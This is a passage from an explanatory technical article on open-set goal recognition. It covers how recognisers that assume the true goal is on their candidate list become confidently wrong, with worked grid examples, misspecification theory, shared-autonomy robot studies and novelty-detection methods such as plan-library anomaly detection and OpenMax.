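# Open-set goal recognition: inferring goals that are not on the observer's list

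## Goal recognition and the list of candidate goals

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. It is a problem in artificial intelligence closely related to automated planning. A planner is given a goal and looks for a sequence of actions that will reach it, while a goal recognition system is given some of the actions and infers the goal. Plan recognition, an older and wider problem, also includes inferring the rest of the agent's plan. Researchers have wanted to use such inferences to care for elderly people, to help robots work beside humans, and to detect intruders in computer networks.

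Almost every goal recognition method is given a list of goals the agent might have and reports which one best fits the agent's behaviour. Sometimes the list is complete. A pedestrian at a crossing with four exits, for example, will presumably leave by one of them. In other settings, the agent may have a goal that is not on the list. *Closed-set recognition* assumes that the true goal is on the list, while *open-set recognition* allows that it may be missing. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes the closed set as the standard formulation in much of the literature and leaves the open set to future work, for which a recogniser would need ways to notice novelty and discover goals.

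### The task and its parts

The *actor* is the agent under observation. The *observer* is the person or system that wants to know the actor's goal, and the *recogniser* is the algorithm the observer uses to infer it. The *candidate set*, or inventory, contains the goals that the recogniser considers. An *unlisted goal* is one that the actor pursues but the candidate set lacks. In the usual setting, called keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer and so neither helps nor deceives the observer.

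*A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) defines a recognition task as a domain model, an initial state, a set 𝒢 of goal hypotheses and a sequence O of observations. In the most common version, the domain model consists of facts, which can be true or false, and actions, each with a cost, the facts it requires and the facts it changes. A goal is a set of facts that the actor wants to make true, such as the robot being in a certain corner and holding the ball. The observations are usually actions, and some may be missing. A plan fits the observations if it contains them in the same order, even with other steps in between. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a fits the observations b, d, a but not b, d, c.

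The output varies. A filter returns the goals in 𝒢 that are compatible with O. Other recognisers rank the goals, or attach a probability to each by Bayes' rule:

P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

Here P(G) is the prior probability of the goal, P(O | G) is the likelihood of seeing O from an actor that pursues G, and α is the constant that makes the resulting probabilities sum to one across the goals in 𝒢. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, almost no approach uses an informative prior, so the goals start out equally probable. With equal priors, only the likelihood distinguishes one goal from another, and recognisers differ mainly in how they obtain it.

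### Three families of recogniser

The oldest family of methods uses a *plan library*, a stored collection of known ways to achieve known goals. A library is often hierarchical, with each goal broken down into subtasks and then into actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, cites libraries for attacking networks and for making pasta, and notes that a library may also contain rules about the order of steps and the conditions they need. The recogniser looks for stored plans that would explain the observed actions, much as a parser looks for the grammatical structure of a sentence. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) recommends this approach for domains such as video games, where the designer knows the possible plans in advance.

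*Planning-based recognition* does not use a plan library. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, kept the list of goals but replaced the stored plans with a domain model, from which a planner can build plans as needed. Their recogniser computes the lowest plan cost for each listed goal twice, once without constraints and once with the observations as required steps, and keeps the goal if the two costs are equal. Later variants need less planning. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, count how many of each goal's landmarks the actor has already reached, where landmarks are facts that every plan for the goal must make true at some point. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) combines planning with the hierarchy of the old libraries, so that each candidate is a network of tasks.

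The third family learns from data or from practice. One approach trains a policy for each goal, which is a rule that picks an action in each state, and then finds the policy that best matches what the actor did. GRAQL learns the value of each action for each goal by trial and error. GRAIL learns its policies from recorded demonstrations, including those by clumsy actors or actors with fixed habits, and scores each goal by how closely its policy reproduces the observed actions. Another approach trains a single classifier that maps a stretch of movement straight to a goal label. The boundaries between families are not settled. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) treats probabilistic filters as a separate family, and its own system runs a learned trajectory generator once per candidate goal.

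Most of these designs need a stored plan, a pair of planner runs or a trained policy for every goal on the list, which is one reason lists are short. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, tested domains that averaged between two and twenty candidate goals. In the largest domain, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell one of twenty words. With half the actions visible, the optimal planner took about 1,420 seconds on an average problem. A greedy planner took 53 seconds, but it placed the right word among the most likely in only 54% of the problems, compared with 100% for the optimal planner. The GRAIL experiments use at most six goals in a small maze and four for a robot arm.

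### The Ramírez–Geffner likelihood

The 2009 filter is too strict. It keeps a goal only if the actor's behaviour so far could be part of a perfectly efficient plan for reaching it, and real actors are not always efficient. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an actor who crosses an 11×11 grid towards one of six destinations by a path that is not a shortest path to any of them. The filter rejects all six, including the one the actor reaches.

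Their 2010 paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a comparison of two costs. For each goal G, the planner finds the cheapest plan that complies with the observations and the cheapest plan that does not, and Δ is the first cost minus the second. If plans become exponentially less likely as they get more expensive, then

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = e^(−βΔ)

and since the two probabilities must add up to one,

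P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

The *rationality parameter* β sets the strength of the actor's assumed preference for lower-cost plans. When β is near zero, the actor is modelled as acting almost at random. When complying with the observations costs the same as not complying, Δ is zero and the likelihood is one half. When the observed actions are part of a lowest-cost plan for G and avoiding them would cost more, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half. If no plan for G can avoid them, the likelihood is 1.

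Suppose an actor moves north, south, east or west on a 10×10 grid, one cell at a time, and each move has a cost of 1. It starts at (0,0), and the observer sees it move north six times, to (0,6). The candidate goals are A at (6,3), B at (6,1) and C at (0,9).

A is nine moves from the start. A plan for A that includes the six observed moves has to climb to (0,6), go six cells east and come back three south, which makes fifteen. So Δ is 15 − 9 = 6. For B the same reasoning gives 17 − 7 = 10. C is different, because the observed moves lie on the straight line to it. Complying costs nine, and any plan that skips one of the six moves must leave the column and return to it, which costs eleven, so Δ is −2. With β = 1 and equal priors:

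| Goal | Cheapest cost with the observations | Cheapest cost otherwise | Δ | P(O given G) | P(G given O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (6,3) | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.3% |
| B (6,1) | 17 | 7 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.005% |
| C (0,9) | 9 | 11 | −2 | 0.88 | 99.7% |

After one move north, C has a probability of 47%, and A and B have 27% each, because an actor heading for A or B could have started with a step east just as efficiently. After three moves, C has 63% and A has 36%. These probabilities depend considerably on β. At β = 0.1, C would have only 47% after the same six moves.

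Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that the formula contains an approximation. It compares the cost of the best plan that matches the observations with the cost of the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many equally good plans there are. On the grid, 84 shortest routes lead to A, and only one opens with three moves north. An actor choosing among them at random would open that way about 1.2% of the time. The formula puts the probability at 50%, because the best matching plan and the best non-matching plan both cost nine. The approximation is more reasonable when the two costs differ, as they do for all three goals after the sixth move.

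The constant α matters more for unlisted goals because it makes the probabilities sum to one over the candidate set. If C were removed from the list, the same calculation would still divide the full 100% between A and B.

### The assumption in the definition

Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 definition includes a set of possible goals but does not explicitly require the true goal to be in it. In their experiments, however, the true goal was always in the set, because they made each test problem by taking a hidden goal from the set, computing an optimal plan for it and showing the recogniser a sample of the plan's actions. Later authors put the requirement in the definition itself. Pereira and colleagues define the set of possible goals 𝒢 as including the correct hidden goal G* (G* ∈ 𝒢) and a solution as a nonempty subset of 𝒢, so a recogniser cannot answer "none of these". In *Goal Recognition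 via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) define the observations as an extract from a plan for one of the listed goals, and acknowledge that this "bakes into the definition" the assumption that the list contains a goal that explains the observations.

Newer work also assumes that the actor's goal is in the candidate set. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) posits a single correct hypothesis within the set. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) does the same, although its recogniser is a language model. Anschel and Keren at least list this among their explicit assumptions: the candidate set is finite, the observer knows it, and the actor is heading for one of its members. In an appendix, they also test what happens when the actor's goal is not in the set.

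The usual measures of success also depend on the assumption that the actor's goal is on the list. For their 2010 experiments, Ramírez and Geffner report the share of problems in which the hidden goal was among those rated most likely. If the goal were unlisted, that share would be zero for any recogniser, and one that spread its probability evenly would score no better than one that was certain of a wrong answer. Meneguzzi and Pereira report that most later approaches use variations of the 2009 problems and data. High scores on those problems are good evidence that a recogniser can tell listed goals apart, but no evidence of how it behaves when the actor's goal is unlisted.

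### Four ways to fall outside what the observer knows

Planning-based recognition does away with the plan library, but Gal Kaminka, a researcher on plan recognition, writes in the abstract of a grant proposal, *Agent-Centered Plan and Goal Recognition*, that it reinforces the assumption that the observer knows the actor's potential goals. A planner needs a goal to plan for, so the list of candidate goals becomes an explicit input. Pattison and Long (2010), in *Domain Independent Goal Recognition*, had already observed that Ramírez and Geffner's method needs a small set of possible goals from outside. Kaminka draws two open problems from this assumption. The first is recognising combinations of known goals, as when an actor interleaves steps towards two of them, and the second is recognising novel goals, which the actor knows and pursues but the observer does not know.

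This section adds two further distinctions, one between a new goal and a new way to reach an old goal, and one between a goal the observer could have written down and one it could not. The resulting division into four cases extends Kaminka's and is not standard in the field.

*An unfamiliar plan for a listed goal.* The actor wants C, which is on the list, but pursues it in a way the observer has never met. A plan library has no entry for this. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) gives the main limitation of library-based methods as recognising only known plans. A planning-based recogniser handles this better because it constructs its own plans. Learned recognisers can have the same problem as libraries. In one GRAIL experiment, the actors favoured a route that was as short as the alternatives but was not the one that had dominated GRAQL's training.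 With two candidate goals, GRAQL had an F₁ score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of only 0.3 to 0.5, effectively chance. GRAIL, which had learned from demonstrations that favoured the same route as the actors, scored 1. A longer list would not have helped GRAQL, because the actors' goals were already on it.

An actor may be pursuing *an unlisted combination of listed goals*. An actor with errands at both C and A may well begin with six moves north, and the recogniser will then report C, which is only half of the goal. In Ramírez and Geffner's intrusion problems, the list covers combinations of up to three attacks on three different servers. An intruder who also plans to attack a fourth server therefore has an unlisted goal, though each part of it is familiar. Planning-based recognisers can score a combination once someone lists it. This is harder for library-based recognisers,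 because it is unclear when two stored plans add up to a plan for both goals. But the number of planner runs grows quickly as goals are added. Ten goals allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, which require 2,026 planner runs at two runs each.

An unlisted goal may still be one that the observer's vocabulary, the stock of facts in its domain model, can express. If the model can describe the actor's position on the grid, it can describe the actor at (0,8) as easily as at (0,9), yet the list of three goals leaves out 97 such cells. Pereira and colleagues use an example in which the candidate words are RED, BED and SAD. An actor spelling BAD uses the same blocks and the same actions, and BAD is excluded only because it is not on the list. Six blocks can form 720 different towers of full height, but Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser considers only twenty words. In principle, the observer could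 generate the missing goal from facts it already has.

Some unlisted goals cannot be expressed in the model's vocabulary. Suppose the actor is walking north to keep out of sight of a camera, or to meet a friend wherever the friend happens to be. If the model contains only facts about the actor's own position, no set of those facts states the goal, and a search through all 100 cells would miss it. Someone would have to extend the model before the recogniser could consider that goal. How many goals fall into this class depends on how the recogniser represents goals. A classifier with one output for each goal in its training data cannot express any unlisted goal. Anschel and Keren's network takes a candidate's coordinates as input, so it can represent any point on the floor, but not the goal of meeting the friend.

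## What a recogniser reports when the true goal is not on its list

In the grid example, the actor walks six cells north from (0,0) and the recogniser gives C, the cell at (0,9), a probability of 99.7%. Now suppose that the actor is heading for C but the observer never put C on the list. The likelihoods of the other two goals stay as they were, at 0.0025 for A and 0.00005 for B. But the probabilities now have to add up to one over A and B alone, so

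P(A | O) = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.00005) ≈ 98%.

The recogniser assigns almost as high a probability to the wrong goal as it did to the right one. Goal A is at (6,3), and an actor heading there would have no reason to walk three rows past it before turning east.

The table follows the same calculation from the actor's first move to its ninth, with β = 1 throughout.

| Moves north | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B | Probability of A with C listed | Probability of A without C |
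|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 33% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 36% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 12% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 | 0.3% | 98% |
| 9 | 0.000006 | 0.0000001 | 0.0007% | 98% |

Up to the third move, the actor could still be on a shortest path to A but has already overshot B, so the rise in A's probability is reasonable given the list. From the fourth move on, the actor is walking away from both. Each further step adds 2 to Δ for both goals and soon cuts both likelihoods by a factor of about seven. The ratio between them hardly changes, so A's probability stays at 98%, even though its likelihood has fallen to six in a million by the time the actor reaches (0,9).

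### Relative and absolute fit

The missing goal does affect the calculation. With equal priors, the average of the likelihoods over the list is the probability that the recogniser's model assigns to the observations. After six moves, this average is 0.29 with C on the list and 0.0013 without it, more than 200 times lower. Bayes' rule then divides by the average, so the result only compares the listed goals with each other and is the same whether they all fit well or all fit badly. If the list has only one goal, that goal gets 100% whatever the actor does. An observer could compare the average with a threshold, but recognisers do not usually report it.

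The probability that the recogniser gives to the wrong goal depends partly on the designer's choice of β and scoring rule. After six moves, A gets only 57% with β = 0.1, but 99.97% with β = 2. *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, by Vered, Kaminka and Biham, uses a different rule. It scores each goal by dividing the cost of the ideal plan for that goal by the cost of the path so far plus the best continuation to the goal. On the grid, A scores 9/15 and B scores 7/17, or 59% and 41% when normalised, so A still ranks first, though with less than the earlier 98%. The paper's reason for using this ratio is that an actor whose path is much longer than the ideal one is probably pursuing some other goal. But the algorithm's last step divides each score by the sum of all the scores, so that other goal can only be another one on the list.

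Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 filter would have done better here. No optimal plan for A or B includes six moves north, so the filter would return an empty set, and the observer would at least know that something is wrong. The 2010 formula tolerates detours that the filter does not, but it can never return an empty set because it normalises its likelihoods.

Recognisers that report the highest score without using probabilities lose the same information. For example, Pereira and colleagues use a list of the words RED, BED and SAD. An actor who wants to spell BAD builds the tower from the bottom, so it first puts A on D. Only SAD needs that step, so a recogniser that counts progress towards each listed word will favour SAD. It will probably still favour SAD when the actor finishes by putting B on top.

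### When more evidence makes things worse

When the true goal is not on its list, a recogniser can become more confident in a wrong goal as observations accumulate. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when none of its hypotheses is true. Under suitable conditions, the posterior in such a model concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk, in 1966, with the first analysis of what happens to this posterior as the data grow without limit. Kleijn and van der Vaart later treated much more general models in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006).

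The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution of the observations and q is the distribution that a hypothesis predicts, then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis predicts the observations perfectly, and grows as its predictions get worse. If the observations are independent, each one changes the log of the odds between hypotheses 1 and 2 by D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁) on average. After n observations, the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 are therefore roughly

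e^(n[D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁)]).

The two divergences affect the exponent only through their difference. If both hypotheses are badly wrong but one is slightly less so, the recogniser will eventually assign that one a probability near 1.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates this with a coin. The list contains two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and 100 tosses give 60 heads. The odds for 0.8 are then 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. Yet a coin that landed heads 80% of the time would give 60 heads or fewer in 100 tosses only about four times in a million. The false certainty does build more slowly than justified certainty would, because the log odds grow a third as fast when the true probability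 is 0.6 as when it is 0.8.

If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, but the posterior usually still moves far from 50–50. Heads and tails rarely balance exactly, and a surplus of four either way gives odds of 256 to one. In about three out of four runs of 100 tosses, an observer with these two hypotheses would end up more than 99% sure of one of them, with chance determining which.

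These results need conditions that goal recognition does not always meet. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the results can fail even when the prior gives some weight to hypotheses near the closest one. This matters mostly for models with infinitely many hypotheses. For a short list of goals, the bigger problem is that the classical results assume independent observations from a single distribution, whereas an actor's next move depends on where it is. The paper's preliminary extension allows observations from different distributions but still requires them to be independent.

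The theorem therefore indicates how a goal recogniser may behave but does not guarantee it. On the grid, confidence in A rises over the first four moves, as expected from the theorem, then levels off at 98% because later moves count equally against both goals. If the actor's moves kept favouring A over B, confidence in A would approach 100%.

The closest hypothesis may not resemble the true goal in any way that matters to the observer, because the divergence compares predicted behaviour, not consequences. For example, an intruder copying files off a server may behave much like an administrator making a backup. If "make a backup" is on the list and "steal the files" is not, the closest listed goal is the harmless one.

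### Unfamiliar plans

Experiments on goal recognition provide mostly indirect evidence about this, because they vary the actor's plans or the length of the list but keep the true goal on it.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes plan libraries as tedious to specify and possibly incomplete. *Discovering Underlying Plans Based on Shallow Models* (2018) points out that matching observations against a library no longer works if the actor follows a plan that the library lacks. A strict matcher then finds no match, and the observer cannot tell whether the goal is new or only the plan is. A tolerant matcher returns the nearest stored plan, which may belong to another goal.

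Measurements of this failure are harder to find than descriptions of it. Vered and her co-authors compared their planner-based method with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from sample paths, which they used to represent library methods. They called testing the model on unfamiliar plans "a valid, but futile exercise", because their own method would obviously be superior. So they tested the hidden Markov model only on plans it had learned, in 110 navigation problems.

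In *Mirroring* (Vered, 2018), the hidden Markov model ranked the true goal first for 37.4% of the observations when given 20 training paths per problem, compared with 37.2% for the planner-based method. With 95 paths, the hidden Markov model improved to 46.8%, but its training time doubled from 5.5 to 11 hours. Stored experience therefore helps when the actor's plans resemble the stored ones. The prediction that library methods fail when the plans differ is very plausible, but these experiments do not test it.

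Planning-based recognisers have a milder form of the same weakness. Their usual test problems come from planning programs that build a plan step by step, using a rule of thumb to choose what to try next. These programs tend to favour some plans over others that would work as well. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* instead used SymK, a planner that can produce several distinct plans for one goal, to generate five plans for each of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 problems. The study then hid some of the actions and ran Pereira and colleagues' landmark-based recogniser on the plans. In one blocks problem, with half the actions hidden, the recogniser identified the goal word in only one of the five versions.

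The study introduces the Version Coverage Score, which is the share of a goal's five versions that the recogniser gets right. A recogniser counts as resilient on that goal if its score reaches a chosen threshold. With 10% of the actions visible, the share of the recogniser's selected goals that were correct fell from 81% at the most lenient threshold to 13% when all five versions had to be right. With half the actions visible, it fell from 91% to 54%, and with every action visible, only from 95% to 93%.

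Some of that decline comes from the measure, because a recogniser with an independent 80% chance on each version would get all five right only about a third of the time. The study also tested just one recogniser. Still, the result for the blocks problem is hard to explain away, and suggests that scores on the older problems overstate how well a recogniser handles an actor that plans differently from the program that generated the tests.

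The study's accuracy figures would be a poor guide to how the recogniser handles unlisted goals. Accuracy here means the share of listed goals that the recogniser correctly labels as true or false. Suppose the list has 20 goals, including the true one, and the recogniser selects a single wrong goal. It has made two mistakes, selecting the wrong goal and rejecting the right one, so its accuracy is 90%. If the true goal is missing from the list, the same selection is only one mistake among 19 goals, and accuracy rises to about 95%.

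The procedure that generates the problems produces a set of candidate goals and then adds the true one, so the true goal is always on the list. An easy way to create a test of unlisted goals would be to skip that step and check that the generator had not produced the true goal by itself.

### Learned recognisers and longer lists

An observer who worries about leaving out the true goal might simply list more goals. The experiments by Elhadad and colleagues give an idea of the price. For each state s in the observed path, GRAIL takes the squared difference between the action that π_g, its policy for goal g, would choose and the action a that the actor took. The goal's score is minus the average over the T steps:

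S(g) = −(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖²

GRAIL reports the goal with the highest score, and a perfect match scores zero. GRAQL, the older system in the comparison, converts its learned action values into a probability for each action under each goal. It then reports the goal whose probabilities have the smallest total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actor's behaviour.

In one set of maze problems, the actor makes needless turns before each move, which makes its behaviour suboptimal but doesn't change its route. The table gives the F₁ scores with 10% and 30% of the path visible. The GRAIL column shows results for the simplest version of GRAIL, which learns by copying the demonstrated actions.

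| Goals on the list | Random guess is right | GRAQL, 10% visible | GRAIL, 10% visible | GRAQL, 30% visible | GRAIL, 30% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

GRAQL's score falls from 0.83 to 0.31 as the list grows, but guessing also gets harder, and with six goals 0.31 is still nearly twice the chance rate. The scores also vary a lot between problems, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for GRAQL's 0.83. The layout of the maze explains part of the drop. The first two goals, (7,1) and (7,7), are at opposite ends of one side of the maze, and the full list of six in Elhadad and colleagues includes (7,3) and (7,5) between them. It is hard to tell from the start of a path which of several nearby cells the actor will end up in. Longer lists tend to have this problem because goals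 added to the same space are closer together on average.

Neither system can answer "none of these". GRAIL gives the same answer for scores of −0.1 and −0.2 as for scores of −1 and −2. The scores may also be less informative when the true goal is unlisted, because the actor is likely to pass through states that no demonstration covered, and each maze policy learned from only seven demonstrations. Elhadad and colleagues leave open-set recognition to future work.

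### Taking the true goal off the list

None of these experiments removes the true goal from the list, so none measures how often a closed-set recogniser is confidently wrong when the true goal is unlisted. Anschel and Keren's appendix includes such a test, as does research on assistive robots, where the mistake has immediate physical effects. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or keyboard while the robot infers what the person is reaching for and takes over part of the movement. The robot usually has a fixed list of possible targets.

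Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, tested a simulated arm whose recogniser had two targets on its list, one green and one purple. In one task the arm had to go to a red target that was not on the list. The recogniser, like Ramírez and Geffner's, treated less efficient movements as exponentially less likely. To isolate the effect of the missing target, the team gave the recogniser an optimal path to the red target. The path fit neither listed target well, but it fit one better than the other, and that target's probability quickly went to 1.

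The team then worked out what a robot would do with that probability. Under one natural rule, a robot with n listed targets takes a share of control equal to

(nP − 1) / (n − 1),

where P is the probability of the most likely target. The robot's share is zero when all the targets are equally likely and one when it is certain. With P at 1, the person reaching for the red target would have had no control at all. Zurek and colleagues' own system estimated how well each target explained the movement in absolute terms, and on the same path it would have left the person in full control.

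This comparison uses a single path, a simulated arm and two listed targets, so it shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often. The team notes that the probability would stay moderate if the person's movement happened to be equally unlikely for every listed target. The fair coin example suggests that even this protection is unreliable when behaviour is noisy.

The team's main comparison system also had trouble when the true target was not listed. It picked the most likely target but set its share of control by how near the arm was to that target, ignoring the probability. When the true target was listed, the arm moved smoothly to the right place. When the person wanted the unlisted red target, their intended path ran close to the green one, so the robot took control and moved the arm towards green, and the person had to steer against it. The same thing happened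 when the person wanted to pour out a cup, a skill the robot did not know.

*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives an example with a different outcome. A person wants to open the fridge, which is not on the robot's list of goals, and the robot becomes unsure of the task and gives no help. An unlisted goal that lies between the listed ones may leave the recogniser undecided for a while, whereas one that lies nearer to a particular listed goal will make it confident in that goal. Practice does not help in either case, because the list does not change. Someone who opens the fridge every day for a month will get no more assistance on the last day than on the first.

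People can cause a similar failure by ruling out the true goal themselves. Vered and her co-authors showed 19 people an object moving through a three-dimensional space and asked them to rank six possible destinations and rule out any that no longer seemed possible. All six stayed on the screen, but participants repeatedly ignored a point in mid-air and a point on the other floor. They did much worse than the program when one of those two was the true destination. In a second experiment, 20 people watched hand-drawn shapes appear one edge at a time, and some ruled out the correct shape early on. A program that discards unlikely goals to save time can also discard the true one.

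An assistive robot's mistake can also become evidence for the wrong goal. If the recogniser infers what the person wants from the arm's actual movement, and the robot mistakenly pushes the arm towards the green target, that movement counts as evidence that the person wanted green. Jonnavittula and Losey guard against this by using the person's joystick commands as evidence rather than the robot's actions.

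## Detecting that no listed goal fits

To notice an unlisted goal, an observer needs to know how well the best listed goal explains the behaviour, not just that it beats the others. *Novelty detection* means deciding that an observation fits none of the known classes, without saying what it is instead. In goal recognition, this comes down to scoring every listed goal, taking the best score and rejecting the whole list if that score is too low:

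reject if max s(O, G) < θ

Here s(O, G) is the score of goal G given the observations O, the maximum is over the candidate set, and θ is a threshold the observer chooses. The observer has to take the score before normalizing the probabilities to sum to one, because normalization hides a bad fit.

In the grid example without C on the list, A is always the best listed goal, and its likelihood falls from 0.12 after the fourth move to 0.018 after the fifth. With θ = 0.05, the recogniser would therefore reject the list at the fifth move, even though A's normalised probability is 98%.

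The rule does not specify which score to use or where to set the threshold. Much of the work on these choices comes from surveillance and image classification.

### Plan libraries in reverse

A plan library normally contains the plans that the observer wants to recognise, but the one Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka use in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* contains only normal behaviour. The system reports an anomaly when the actor does something that matches nothing in the library. This suits places like airport terminals, where normal behaviour is easy to record but there are very few recorded attacks to learn from.

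Some earlier systems calculate how likely the behaviour is under a model of normal activity and raise an alarm below a threshold. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka argue that this often wastes effort. The observer only needs to know whether any explanation exists, so there is no need to rank the explanations. Their library is a graph in which some links divide a plan step into smaller steps and others put the steps in order. Each step has conditions on what the observer can see, such as the actor's position. For each new observation, the recogniser does the following:

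1. It finds the plan steps whose conditions match the observation.
2. It marks those steps with the time of the observation.
3. It copies the marks upwards to the larger steps that contain them, leaving out any that conflict with earlier observations.
4. It collects the complete paths from the top of the library to the bottom that carry the current time.

If no path through the plan library matches the observations, the behaviour is anomalous. The worst-case running time is proportional to the number of matching steps times the depth of the library. The model lets an actor drop one plan and start another at any time, so switching plans is not in itself anomalous. *Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand, 2009) adds minimum and maximum durations, which let the recogniser reject a step that matches at every instant but goes on too long.

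The first experiments used paths from CAVIAR, a collection of surveillance videos. The researchers added noise to imitate camera-tracking errors and made 100 versions each of a normal path, a path that curved differently towards the end, and a path on which the person turned back. They built the library from 100 noisy versions of the normal path, storing each as a sequence of 55 cm squares on the floor. The squares overlapped by an adjustable margin, which served as the threshold, so a person could stray slightly without setting off an alarm.

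With margins of 11 to 15 cm, the system flagged every path with the different curve and none of the normal ones. But these scores don't account for timing. At margins up to about 12 cm, the average alarm came before the person had done anything abnormal, so a correct flag didn't mean the system had detected the abnormal movement. Timing was best at 16 cm, with 1% of alarms too early and 1% too late. In the test with people turning back, the system caught all of them within about 2.5 seconds of the turn, using a margin of 15 cm.

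The researchers also had 164 normal trajectories from a commercial tracker. They repeatedly built a library from about nine tenths of these and tested it on the rest. The false-alarm rate averaged 2.375% over ten rounds, which corresponds to four false alarms in all. At that rate, a hall with 10,000 visitors a day would produce about 240 false alarms daily. The evidence on detection is much thinner, because this data included only two abnormal trajectories. The system flagged both, one from a person who turned back and one from a person who stood still for too long.

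Someone with an unlisted goal may also behave normally. For these cases, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka add a second module that ranks the remaining explanations by their expected harm to the observer. In their example, a passenger bends down, with a 60% chance that she is picking something up and a 40% chance that she is putting a bag down. If putting it down has a harm of 10 and picking it up has none, the expected harms are 4 and 0, so the module ranks the less likely explanation first. This helps only if the dangerous plan is already in the library.

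### Open space

A plan library can return no match, but a classifier trained on examples gives an answer for any input. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal account of the resulting problem. Its example is a classifier that learns to separate pictures of dogs from pictures of frogs and birds. The classifier represents each picture as a list of numbers, which is a point in space, and divides the space with a flat boundary. It labels every picture on one side a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training data, so it also labels a raccoon on that side a dog.

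*Open space* is the part of the space far from all training examples, where the classifier has no good basis for assigning a label. Scheirer and colleagues define the *open-space risk* of a classifier f as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where f(x) is 1 if the classifier assigns x to the class and 0 if it does not. O is the open space, and S is a large region that contains both O and the training examples. The risk is the share of the territory labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog.

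Suppose there is only one dimension, the known dogs lie between 0 and 1, and S runs from −10 to 10. A classifier that labels everything above 0 a dog covers ten units, nine of them in open space, so its risk is 90%. One that stops at 1.5 covers 1.5 units, 0.5 of them in open space, so its risk is 33%. A classifier that covered only the range of the known dogs would have zero risk, but it might reject the next dog. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the open-space risk and a weighted measure of the errors on the training data. Their classifier adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so the region labelled "dog" is a slab instead of half the space.

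A closed-set goal recogniser has the same problem as the original dog classifier, because it assigns every possible path on the grid to one of its listed goals.

### Softmax and OpenMax

Neural network classifiers usually end with a *softmax* function, which converts the network's raw scores into probabilities. If v_j is the raw score, or activation, for class j, then

P(j | x) = e^(v_j) / Σ e^(v_i)

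where the sum is over all the known classes. It would be natural to reject an input when the highest probability is low. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between activations. Activations of 3, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 84%, and so do activations of −7, −9 and −10. An input far from all the training data can also make one activation much larger than the rest, which brings its probability close to 100%.

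Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, point out that a threshold on softmax rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. Only a small fraction of inputs from unknown classes make the network uncertain. Other researchers had produced "fooling" images that are unrecognizable to people but that a network assigns to a class with near certainty.

Their alternative, OpenMax, also takes into account how far the input is from typical members of each class. The preparation uses only training examples that the network classified correctly:

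1. For each class, average the activations of its examples. The result is a list of numbers that includes the typical activation for every other class as well. For pictures of great white sharks, the activations for other sharks and for whales will usually be fairly high, and the one for baseballs very low.
2. Measure the distance from each example to its class average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20. The fitted curve F_j(d) estimates the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for class j.

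When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by activation and adjusts the top α of them. The class in rank i keeps a share of its activation equal to

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F_i(d_i)

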